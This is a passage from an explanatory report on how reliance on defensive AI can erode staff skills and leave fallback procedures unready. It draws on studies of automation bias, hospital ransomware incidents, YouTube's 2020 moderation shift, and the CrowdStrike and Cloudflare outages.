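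In a separate experiment, the median share of cancers that mammogram readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that the AI affected where they searched as well as what they concluded.

AI can still improve results overall if it is right often enough. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their scans read either with AI support or by the standard method. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

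Attackers look for cases that defensive AI gets wrong, a difficulty that breast screening doesn't face. How much automation bias matters depends on which cases reach a person. An ordinary card-fraud system lets a payment with a low score straight through, so the score can't mislead an investigator. But when an AI agent investigates an alert and recommends treating the payment as genuine, the investigator is in much the same position as Dratsch's radiologists. Telling staff about the problem may not be enough, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

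### Learning with an AI assistant

The best evidence on failure to learn comes from randomised trials. Shen and Tamkin's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports one in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. The gap in scores was about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a study of learning.

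Screen recordings suggest that how the engineers used AI mattered. Those who engaged with the material while using the assistant tended to learn it, and those who delegated the work tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning from the start.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their performance when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

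In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. In the last stage, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the gap doesn't measure the harm from AI. The study also found that people's results with AI overestimated how well they later did without it. A bank that estimated L2 from its investigators' current accuracy with AI would make the same mistake.

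A manager can't easily tell from finished work that someone's skills have weakened. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same output with AI but differ in skill, because one used AI to practise and the other used it instead of practising.

AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared students who studied with and without access to AI. The study session alone raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about a quarter as much again. Part of the benefit remained a week later. Students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, so some of the early gain may not have been learning.

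### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

None of these studies tested fraud investigators, security analysts or content moderators. Their skills could fade faster than doctors' skills because they have to keep learning criminals' new methods, or more slowly if they still handle difficult cases every day.

Pete Shoard, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, predicted in The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that 75% of security operations teams would see their foundational analysis skills erode by 2030. The article doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at the figure or how much erosion counts, so it isn't evidence that skills have declined. Shoard also predicted that 30% of the leaders of such teams would fail to bring generative AI into routine use by 2027, which would give their teams less opportunity to lose skills to it.

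In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D'Hoinne and Shoard describe a more specific mechanism. They expect AI to reduce the need for entry-level staff, which would leave fewer people with the experience to fill senior posts. This is also a forecast, but a plausible one.

Suppose a security team has 30 senior analysts and 60 juniors. Each year 10% of the seniors leave and the firm promotes 5% of the juniors. Three juniors replace the three seniors who leave, so the team still has 30 seniors.

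The firm then adopts AI, cuts the juniors to 10 and keeps that number steady. At the same promotion rate, it now gains one new senior every two years. The number of seniors after *t* years is

S(t) = 5 + 25 × 0.9^t.

This gives 27.5 after one year, about 20 after five, and about 14 after ten. If nothing changed, the number would eventually settle near 5. The firm's everyday losses may stay low throughout because the AI is working.

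The decline is also slow to reverse. Even if the firm went back to 60 juniors after five years, and the new recruits were immediately as ready for promotion as the old ones, it would have only about 24 seniors five years later. In practice, new recruits would need time to learn, so recovery would take longer. The firm could hire seniors from elsewhere, but that would be harder if its competitors had made the same cuts.

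The model leaves out any decline in skill among the seniors who stay, and it uses a fixed promotion rate for juniors. A firm that foresaw the shortage could promote juniors faster, though some might then become seniors before they were ready.

### Skills that may be safe to lose

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people turn their attention to other parts. A doctor with AI might put less effort into watching every frame for polyps and more into exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

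An organisation can estimate how much losing a skill would cost it during AI outages. In the earlier example, the second bank let its investigators and rules lapse, which raised its losses without AI by £6 million a year. If the AI is down for two days a year, the lapse costs about £33,000 a year on average. Keeping a team in practice could easily cost more than that, so the bank might reasonably let the skill lapse. If the lapse instead added £390 million a year, the same two days would cost about £2.1 million, and regular practice would be easier to justify.

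This calculation leaves out the mistakes the AI makes while it is running. The model may start approving a new kind of fraud much more often than it has an outage, and an investigator needs some independent skill to notice. A bank could therefore stop training people to review large numbers of routine payments by hand but still need a few who can tell when the model is wrong.

### Using AI to train people

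AI might also help replace the experience that juniors lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for the result. In the larger Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI but kept no clear benefit after it was removed.

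The timing of AI help may matter. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a learner who gets the same amount of AI help either before or after a period of working alone. Working alone builds up a range of approaches at rate ρ. Help narrows the learner's attention to the approach the AI suggests, and this narrowing fades at rate δ. If each period has length L, early help leaves e^((ρ − δ)L) times as much narrowing at the end as late help does.

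With invented values of 0.2 a week for ρ, 0.1 a week for δ and ten weeks for L, early help leaves about 2.7 times as much. If the narrowing fades faster than the learner finds new approaches (δ > ρ), early help is the better choice. Battu doesn't test this theoretical model on people, but a bank could do so inexpensively. It could have half of its trainees judge each alert before they see the AI's verdict, show the other half the verdict first, and later test both groups without AI.

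To offset the staff cuts in the example, better training would have to raise the promotion rate to six times the original. The firm would have to promote three of its 10 juniors every year to keep 30 seniors.

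## Why backup procedures fail when the AI stops

A bank that keeps its fraud investigators in practice may still be unable to manage without its AI. They also need enough time for the cases the AI used to settle, instructions that fit today's payments, access to the data behind each decision, and a clear signal to take over.

A bank can lose any of these without deciding to. It loses capacity when it sizes its team for only the cases the AI doesn't handle. Instructions go out of date because nobody uses them, so nobody corrects them. A rule that declines foreign purchases above £100 at night might have worked well five years ago and now block thousands of ordinary subscriptions. Investigators can lose access to data if their screens draw on the same service that feeds the model, because one fault then disables both. And there is no signal if the bank never decided who may declare the AI unfit,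 or how bad its results must get first. A night manager who would have to stop £50 million of payments on her own judgement will probably wait for someone more senior.

### How many analysts an outage would take

At a hypothetical bank, a scoring model flags 100,000 payments a day. An AI agent settles 95,000 of them, and people review the other 5,000 at ten minutes each. Those reviews take about 833 hours a day, which requires 119 analysts working seven hours each.

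If the agent stops but the scoring model keeps running, the same flags need about 16,667 hours, or 2,381 analysts. No bank can find 2,262 more trained analysts overnight. The queue grows by 95,000 payments a day with the existing team. After three days it holds 285,000, which would take the team 57 days to clear even if no new flags came in. The agent could clear the queue quickly once it was running again, but by then some shops would have cancelled the orders and some rent payments would be late.

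Working faster doesn't solve the problem. At five minutes a case, the team would review 10% of the flags instead of 5%. To get through them all, each analyst would have to decide a case every 30 seconds, which leaves no time to phone a customer.

The staff shortage during an outage depends on the share of cases the AI normally settles. If that share is *a* and the bank keeps just enough people for the rest, the bank needs 1/(1 − *a*) times as many staff when the AI stops. That is twice as many at 50%, 20 times as many at 95% and 100 times as many at 99%. A better agent therefore makes the fallback harder to staff, unless the bank pays for people it doesn't need on ordinary days.

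### Who pays for the payments nobody reviews

The bank can raise the threshold so the scoring model flags only the 5,000 riskiest payments. It can hold every flagged payment until someone reviews it. Or it can let through any flagged payments the analysts don't reach.

To compare these responses, assume that 2,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments are fraudulent and worth £300 each. Assume also that half of the fraud is among the 5,000 riskiest payments, and that analysts judge every case correctly. On the first day, the results would be:

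| Response | Fraud that gets through | Genuine payments left waiting | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | £300,000 | None | Fraud victims, or the bank if it refunds them |
| Hold payments | None | 93,100 | Customers and merchants |
| Let payments through | £570,000 | None | Fraud victims, or the bank if it refunds them |

Raising the threshold is better than letting payments through because the same analysts review riskier cases. But it requires a score that still works, and criminals who discover the new threshold can stay below it. Holding payments doesn't add to the bank's fraud losses, and other people bear the harm from late wages and lost sales. A bank that judges its fallback by fraud losses alone will therefore hold too many payments. If a bank doesn't have to refund victims, it may let too many through.

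An incident at PayPal in August 2025 combined two of these responses. PayPal's security system, which normally screens out scams, had largely or entirely failed, according to a German newspaper report cited by The Paypers (2025). Unauthorised direct debits then reached banks across Europe (Rolfe, *European banks scramble after PayPal payment glitch sends billions*). German banks responded by blocking PayPal payments. The newspaper put the total above €10 billion, whereas a banking source told Reuters only that it was between hundreds of millions and billions. Online merchants and customers faced delayed payments, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. These reports don't say whether PayPal's filter used AI, but banks would face the same choice if an AI filter failed.

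### When reviewing every alert lowers detection

Too few reviewers can be a problem, but *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which having a security team review as many alerts as it can may also backfire.

In the model, detectors watch a company's network, its individual computers and its industrial equipment, and any one of them can raise an alert. Analysts have time to review a share *p* of the alerts, and the system automatically acts on the rest, for example by blocking a connection. Let P_D be the share of attacks that raise an alert and P_F the share of harmless events that do. An analyst confirms a real attack with probability *d* and wrongly confirms a harmless event with probability *f*. The shares that the system finally acts on are

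D = P_D × [p × d + (1 − p)] for attacks, and

F = P_F × [p × f + (1 − p)] for harmless events.

Aljumaily and colleagues set P_D at 0.984, P_F at 0.143, *d* at 0.90 and *f* at 0.05, which gives these results:

| Alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review lowers detection because analysts see only what the detectors have already flagged, and they wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real attacks they review. They help by clearing false alarms. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so among 10,000 events, moving from 12% review to full review would clear about 1,170 more false alarms and let about 17 more attacks through. That would be worthwhile if each false alarm cut off a hospital ward, but not if it only made an employee log in again.

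The paper calls its result an interior optimum, meaning that the best share of alerts to review lies between none and all, but the two equations don't imply this. D and F both fall linearly as *p* rises, so for any fixed weighting of the two errors, it is best to review either nothing or everything. An interior optimum could arise if analysts grew less accurate as they reviewed more, or if they started with the alerts where their judgement helps most.

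These results come from a simulation that uses illustrative numbers, not data from a working security team. In the model, detectors miss attacks independently of one another, analysts' accuracy never changes, and analysts review a random selection of alerts. Most importantly, the model counts every unreviewed alert as successfully handled by the system. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption produces the fall in detection, and that more human review becomes worthwhile if the automatic response can fail.

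In the extreme case, an outage stops the automatic response and unreviewed alerts wait in a queue. The (1 − *p*) term then disappears from both equations. A team that can review 12% of alerts stops only about 11% of attacks, down from 97%, even though the detectors still work. Each additional alert the team reviews now raises detection, so the best staffing for a normal day can be far too low for an outage.

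The paper also suggests a feedback loop that would make this worse. If analysts lose skill through automation, *d* falls and leaving more alerts to the AI becomes the better choice in the model. That would presumably give analysts even less practice.

### YouTube without its moderators

There is little public evidence from real outages of defensive AI, but systems have sometimes lost a different part, such as their human reviewers. In March 2020 YouTube began sending many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its automated systems remove more videos without human review and accepted that some harmless ones would be removed too, as it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020). It could have removed only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, but that would have left more harmful videos online.

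YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months according to Tubefilter (2020), or 5.6 million according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Removals more than tripled for suspected violent extremism and for content that might harm children, where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

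MyJoyOnline reports that appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439. Reinstatements rose faster, from about 41,000 to more than 160,000, according to The Verge Today, although some of those may have followed appeals from an earlier quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled from 25% to 50%, which is the clearest sign that accuracy fell. If the system had removed more videos at the same error rate, there would have been more appeals, but about the same share would have succeeded.

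The total number of wrongful removals is unknown because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They also had less reason than usual to appeal, because YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes (its penalties against channels) for videos it removed without human review.

In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. During the shortage of reviewers, YouTube had removed a record number of videos in a single quarter, while Facebook's removals fell steeply after many of its moderators went home, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

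When YouTube lost reviewers but kept its AI, the results showed how much the reviewers had been correcting. In an ordinary quarter, they clear millions of videos that YouTube's systems have wrongly flagged. The episode also shows that a company can replace missing reviewers with AI within weeks if it is willing to wrongly remove more videos. It can't show how well people cope without AI, because YouTube's systems kept running.

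Replacing the software with people would have been much harder than making its filter stricter, which a platform can do in an afternoon. YouTube's software was the first to detect 95% of the videos it removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Without it, users or staff would have had to find about 119,000 videos a day at that quarter's volume, and a platform can't make moderators watch 20 times as much video.

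### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals hit by cyberattacks have to work without their computers. In May 2021 criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware, and the service switched off all its IT systems to contain the damage. Recovery took more than four months. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) reports on eight focus groups in which 36 staff discussed how they had coped.

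Many staff had never kept records on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to train them during the crisis. Backup systems held basic patient data for only the last 7 to 15 days, and that data soon became useless. Radiotherapy staff couldn't find out which patients to contact about cancelling treatment, and clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose treatments from memory. One participant called the impact "negligible" in services that still used paper records.

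The health service also had no documented plans for responding to a cyberattack or recovering from ransomware on this scale, apart from a plan for one system, according to The Stack. SC Media reports that it had no list of the clinical systems to restore first either, so response teams could not start with the most urgent ones. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, British clinicians said they had lacked leadership and defined protocols when they switched to paper during night shifts in earlier incidents.

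Lost data limited what even capable staff could do. *When all computers shut down* describes an attack that disabled every computer at a teaching hospital. Births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits continued at their usual level, but surgery and emergency visits dropped sharply. Clinical activity rose by 30% when the electronic records and laboratory system came back, and by 50% when the imaging archive came back. At a radiotherapy clinic described in *Are you ready for a cyberattack?*, staff gave three patients one treatment session too many or too few because data had been lost.

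The best measurements of harm come from the US. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

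An earlier version of the study, *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, compares 163 hospitals hit by 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 with others in the same state but outside the local market. Hospitals can't foresee when an attack will come, so a sudden change in the week of an attack probably results from it. This version puts the rise in deaths at 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison group, and the lower estimate is only marginally significant. It found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so part of the effect may be a change in when or where patients died.

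Some attacks do less damage. During the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, infected hospitals in the UK's National Health Service admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and total activity across the service didn't change significantly, as Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*.

Emergency patients relied largely on other hospitals as a fallback. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency visits. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that at two emergency departments near four attacked hospitals, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360.

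*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, during one attack, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at nearby facilities. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in mortality at neighbouring hospitals across the 74 attacks they studied, but a study of all admissions could miss harm concentrated in a few kinds of emergency.

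These attacks took away records, telephones, laboratories and scanners, so the death rates are weak evidence of what would happen if a bank lost its fraud model. The bank's analysts would normally still have account histories and a working phone. The bank would be worse off in one way, because it can't send its suspicious payments to a competitor for review. The evidence on preparation is the most relevant to a bank. Experienced and committed hospital staff still couldn't treat patients they had no way to identify, and they had to invent procedures that someone could have written down beforehand.

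### Failures that nobody notices

The Irish health service had shut down its own computers, so it knew they were off. A partial failure is harder to recognise. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe an eight-hour breakdown at a London intensive care unit that had a backup plan. If the server failed, staff could open offline charts on any networked computer. If the whole network failed, they could print charts from designated backup machines. Instead, the network failed in patches, which delayed the diagnosis.

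An AI defence can also fail silently, when it keeps running and returning answers but catches fewer attacks. Computers don't crash as they did in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, so nobody starts the backup procedures.

The bank in the earlier example has a model that catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds among a million payments. If these are a day's payments, and criminals change their methods so that the model catches only 600 frauds, the number of alerts, most of them false, falls 5%, from 5,895 to 5,595. Investigators could easily mistake that for a quiet day, but missed frauds quadruple from 100 to 400. At £300 each, the additional 300 cost the bank £90,000 a day. If it takes 30 days to notice, it loses an extra £2.7 million, and a fallback that starts on day 31 recovers none of that money, even if it works perfectly.

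These losses add to L1, the yearly loss with the AI working, so a bank that tests only how well it copes with a complete outage would miss them.

A bank gets a late warning when customers report stolen money, but a company may get no complaint when an intruder quietly copies its database. In Khaleej Times' *AI in cybersecurity* (2026), Mohammad Ismail of the security vendor Cequence Security warns that organisations can start to equate silence with safety. Uzair Gadit, who runs another vendor, Secure.com, adds that a team may see fewer alerts and cleaner dashboards while knowing less about what the system missed. Neither gives data, and both have products to sell, but the arithmetic above shows how this could happen.

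People who check an AI's work can catch a silent failure if they also see the cases the AI let through. YouTube describes human review as a check that improves its systems' accuracy over time. When it cut back that review in 2020, appeals still exposed wrongful removals but not violations the systems missed. Fraud investigators who see only the payments a model flags will likewise miss the fraudulent ones it approves.

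Even a correct warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The Stack reports that before the Irish attack, antivirus software raised numerous alerts about Cobalt Strike, a tool intruders use to control machines, but staff did not escalate them.

In the PayPal incident, suspicious direct debits appeared the week before banks halted the payments on a Monday, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. The lenders were able to flag millions of these debits because they hadn't left all the screening to PayPal.

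## How one faulty update disables a shared defence

The banks in the PayPal incident had their own second check. Organisations that rely on one supplier often have no such check, and a faulty update from that supplier can stop all their systems at about the same time.

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare, which filters and delivers web traffic. About 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025).

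### Why security software can break so much

Security software has to detect an attack before it can block it, so suppliers put it in places where a fault does a lot of damage. Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and starts early so that it can monitor whatever loads after it. If an ordinary program crashes, the user can reopen it, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer. Cloudflare's proxy software, which sits between visitors and a website, checks each request before passing it on. If the proxy fails, visitors can't reach the site even if the site's own servers are working.

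Suppliers also update this software quickly because attackers keep changing tactics. CrowdStrike (2024) describes regular content updates as the way security products adapt to new threats. These updates change what behaviour Falcon looks for without changing the program itself. Cloudflare rebuilt the file used by its bot detection every five minutes and sent it to its entire network. A company that makes word processors can try a new version on a few users for a week, but a security company that did the same would leave most of its customers exposed during that week to attacks it already knew how to stop.

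### Cloudflare's outage, step by step

Many websites want to keep out bots, automated programs that may copy content or try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's machine-learning model scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers write rules that block or allow requests based on the score. The model predicts this from a set of traits called features, which Cloudflare lists in a file on each of its machines. Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail how this file brought down its network.

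At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a database's permissions to make its queries more secure and reliable. The query that built the feature file retrieved every column in a table with a certain name, but it didn't specify a database. It had returned columns from one database, but after the change it also returned the same columns from a second, underlying one, so features appeared in the file more than once.

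The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for up to 200 features, and the model used about 60. The faulty file had more than 200. Cloudflare says the change more than doubled the query's results, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and its account doesn't explain the rest. The newest version of the proxy had no instructions for handling a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

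The errors came and went, which made them hard to diagnose. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes, the network received either a good file and recovered or a bad one and failed. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, partly because several large ones had occurred recently. By coincidence, the company's status page also went down, although it runs on separate infrastructure.

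An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. Engineers first investigated an internal storage service that was failing because of the fault. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by routing two services around the newest proxy. Finding the cause and preparing the repair took almost three hours. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new feature files, and by 14:30 they had sent a good one to the whole network, which restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

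The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, Claude, X, Spotify, Uber and Zoom, among other services, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18, 2025* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, found server errors rather than lost network connections, which fits Cloudflare's explanation.

Customers who wanted to change their Cloudflare settings during the outage often couldn't log in, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Even a customer with a well-rehearsed plan for switching to another supplier might have been unable to start it. Cloudflare's security systems also kept its staff from tools they needed for the repair, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan to prevent further outages.

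### Error pages or wrong scores

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one. On the new version, the faulty file produced error pages for all traffic that depended on bot detection, so in effect the filter failed closed. The old version kept serving traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of genuine visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

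Suppose two online shops use the old proxy. One blocks any request that scores below 30, and the other only records the scores for later study. When the proxy wrongly scores every request as zero, the first shop loses all its customers and the second loses none. If the proxy had reported "no score" instead, the first shop could have written a rule for that case, such as letting visitors browse but asking them to log in before they paid.

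L2 leaves out most of this damage because it includes only losses to attackers, and an error page blocks attackers as well as honest customers. A shop deciding how much to rely on a filter should therefore count lost sales too.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

The fault in CrowdStrike's software went unnoticed for about five months. In February 2024 the company added a new way to detect attackers who abuse the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the method's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that ran it supplied only 20.

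At first the mismatch did no harm, because every detection rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. The tests used the same kind of rule. On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. A checking tool approved both because it was built on the assumption that all 21 inputs existed. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

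CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. In those 78 minutes, it reached millions of machines because the company didn't send this kind of content to a small group first. Only computers that were online and received the update in that period were at risk. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* adds that Linux and macOS computers don't use the updated file, so they were not affected.

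Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to large organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the update didn't fix computers that had already crashed, so staff had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of machines running its Falcon software were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

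The best measurements of the damage come from US hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested from outside whether hospitals' internet-facing systems still responded, and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 disrupted services it found, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical scans, patient records and fetal monitoring. More than half were unrelated to care or could not be identified. About 58% of the disruptions the researchers timed ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

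The study's method treats an unusual drop in responses as a disruption, so it would probably flag a few hospitals on any day. A separate test of the connections that other software uses to request patient records gives a clearer comparison. It recorded an average of 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 on the day of the update. The study measured computer systems, not harm to patients, and some hospitals may have found ways to keep working.

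When ransomware hits one hospital, its neighbours can take in most of the emergency patients it turns away. That is much harder when a third of hospitals have trouble on the same day, so deaths during ransomware attacks may be a poor guide to the harm from a shared failure. Similarly, airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, according to Tully and colleagues, and passengers can't easily rebook with a competitor whose computers have also crashed.

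### What part AI played

Neither outage happened because an AI model misjudged a threat. Cloudflare's file fed a machine-learning model, but the new proxy crashed while loading the file, before the model could score the requests. The old proxy's scores of zero were wrong because scoring had failed, not because the model had misjudged the requests.

CrowdStrike's update contained rules for detecting suspicious behaviour, which the company describes as separate from Falcon's AI. CrowdStrike ships its AI models in full releases of the program, which go through much longer testing than the rules did.

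These outages are therefore evidence about any defence that many organisations share and a supplier updates quickly, whether or not it uses AI. Machine learning can add to the problem when a model needs constant fresh data. Cloudflare says it trains its models on current traffic and keeps updating them because bot operators try to evade detection. Separate AI defences can also make the same mistake without a faulty update, and a supplier can withdraw a defence deliberately, but neither happened in these outages.

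### The price of testing each update first

In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small share of machines, watches for trouble and only then sends it to the rest. This approach reduces the risk of a global outage but leaves most customers with older protection for a little longer.

A supplier that issues a file every five minutes issues about 105,000 a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one file in 100,000 has a fault that stops the whole network for three hours. The supplier would cause about one such outage a year, even though 99.999% of its files were harmless.

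Now suppose the supplier tries each file on 1% of its machines first. Five minutes of testing catches 95% of the harmful faults, and an hour catches 99%. Suppose also that attackers introduce 200 new methods a year that the next file would stop, so each delay gives them that much extra time. The results would be:

| Time spent testing | Global outages | Minutes of global outage a year | Extra minutes a year without the latest protection |
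|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 a year | 189 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 19 years | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 95 years | 1.9 | 12,000 |

The five-minute test avoids about 180 minutes of outage but adds 1,000 minutes of weaker protection, so it is worthwhile if a minute of outage is at least six times as bad as a minute without the latest protection. This is surely true for most websites, because an outage stops everything, whereas an older file still catches most bots. Extending the test to an hour avoids less than eight more minutes of outage and adds 11,000 minutes of weaker protection, so the extension is worthwhile only if a minute of outage is at least about 1,450 times as bad.

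Faults on the test machines cause very little loss in this example. If a fault stops 1% of the network for five minutes once a year, the loss equals about three seconds of global outage. But free users bear more of the risk, because Cloudflare releases new software first to its own employees and then to customers who don't pay.

The assumed fault rate may be too high for a file like Cloudflare's. The company called the November outage its worst since 2019, and at one file every five minutes, it would have issued about 630,000 files in six years. Faults also don't occur at random. Cloudflare's files were harmless until somebody changed the database, and then bad files came one after another. The risk therefore depends more on how often engineers change the surrounding systems than on how many files they send. Testing every file still makes sense, because the engineer who changes a database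 may not know that the file depends on it.

Short tests are good at catching crashes but much worse at catching updates that make a model less accurate, because the extra losses may not become apparent until long after the test ends.

### A second outage seventeen days later

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare's network failed again while the company was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The company made two changes that morning (Cloudflare, 2025). The first let its filter inspect larger requests, and engineers released it in stages. They then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

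Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed in the old proxy for years. Sites that used both the old proxy and a standard set of Cloudflare's rules returned errors for about 25 minutes. These sites accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. Engineers had used the same off switch safely in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule.

The new proxy didn't have the bug. In November the old proxy had done less damage, so having two versions protected some customers each time. This is an argument for keeping two independent versions of a critical filter. But each version has its own bugs, and the company has to maintain both. Cloudflare is replacing the old proxy, so it will eventually lose this accidental protection.

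### What the companies changed

Cloudflare already released software in stages but let configuration changes, such as the feature file and the off switch, skip that process. In its December plan, it conceded that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a later report on the finished work, says that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually and that the system reverses them automatically if errors rise.

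A machine that can't read a new bot-detection file should now keep using the last good one, or let traffic through if it doesn't have one. Keeping the old file is usually better because it still catches bots whose methods haven't changed. The company also built backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services during an outage, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

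A Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026 came from this effort to make the network safer. Engineers had automated the removal of customers' internet addresses from the network, which staff used to do by hand. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that the automation was meant to make a dangerous task safer. According to Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the new program was supposed to fetch only the addresses awaiting deletion, but because of a bug it fetched all the addresses and began deleting them.

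The program worked through the addresses gradually, so engineers could stop it after 50 minutes, before it reached every customer. By then it had withdrawn roughly 25% of the blocks of addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare, about 1,100 of 4,306. Full recovery took just over six hours from the start because the program had also deleted some of the settings that engineers needed to restore service.

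The failures reported since then have been smaller. In June 2026 a hardware fault in Dallas caused errors for about 20 minutes, and a problem with security certificates occurred twice within a week, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) reports that users complained of trouble again on 3 September, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. A few months without an outage as bad as November's is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes work, because Cloudflare had previously gone six years without one.

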